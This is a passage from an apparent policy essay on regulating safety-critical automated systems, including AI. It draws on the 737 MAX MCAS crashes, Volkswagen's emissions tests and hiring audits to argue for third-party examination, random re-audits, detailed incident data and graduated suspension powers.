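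Advocates of third-party audits, including Brundage and colleagues, point to other industries' poor experience with companies "grading their own homework". They also argue that private auditors could take work off governments, which may lack the technical staff and cannot always react quickly. But outside examination failed in two of the three cases here. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years, and New York's employers published independent audits that left out important data. A third-party audit with a predictable test or no pass mark can make a bad product look safer than it is.

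Authorities can use both methods and reserve outside examiners for cases where a mistake would matter most. The 737 MAX panel noted that other aviation authorities choose what to examine based on how critical and how new it is, and on past experience. MCAS should have qualified as new, since it used the stabilizer in a way that the rule-makers had not anticipated. Under the same approach for AI, an outsider would examine any learned component that can cause death or serious injury, and any change in what it is allowed to do. That would include the tunnel system, which the AI Act lets the provider assess itself.

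Providers could assess less dangerous systems themselves if the authority re-examined a random sample in full. If it picked 5% of the files, a company with 20 defective ones would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The company must not be able to predict which files the authority will pick, and the penalty must exceed the cost of a proper assessment.

### Incident reports and the power to suspend

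The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim and completed the flight by hand. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The account mentions no report of the automatic nose-down movements, the most important clue. Incident data are useful only if they are detailed enough to identify the function involved, so an authority should also require the recorded data from such a flight and not rely on the crew's summary.

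Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual telling crews how to respond to a runaway stabilizer. Much like the original approval, this remedy relied on pilots to recognise the problem among several alarms and carry out the procedure correctly. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim as instructed, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. It appears from the flight data that they later switched it back on, and MCAS acted again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States three days after the second crash.

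The FAA had the power to act sooner, but it had no rule, agreed before the first accident, for when flights could continue. For aircraft or cars, a rule like the one for restarting a reactor could require the manufacturer to show, within a set number of days, that a fatal failure was not due to the certified design or that a tested correction had removed the danger. An unexplained gap between test and road results could trigger the same deadline. Volkswagen's regulators questioned the company for 18 months, during which it had little reason to answer truthfully.

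Such a rule would sometimes halt the use of safe products, and switching off every emergency brake after one suspicious crash could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The authority therefore needs measures short of a complete ban. It could first stop deliveries of the new software, then order cars to be returned to the last approved version if the evidence grew stronger. The authority would have to compare the deaths the brake might cause with those it prevents only if that earlier version had the same fault.
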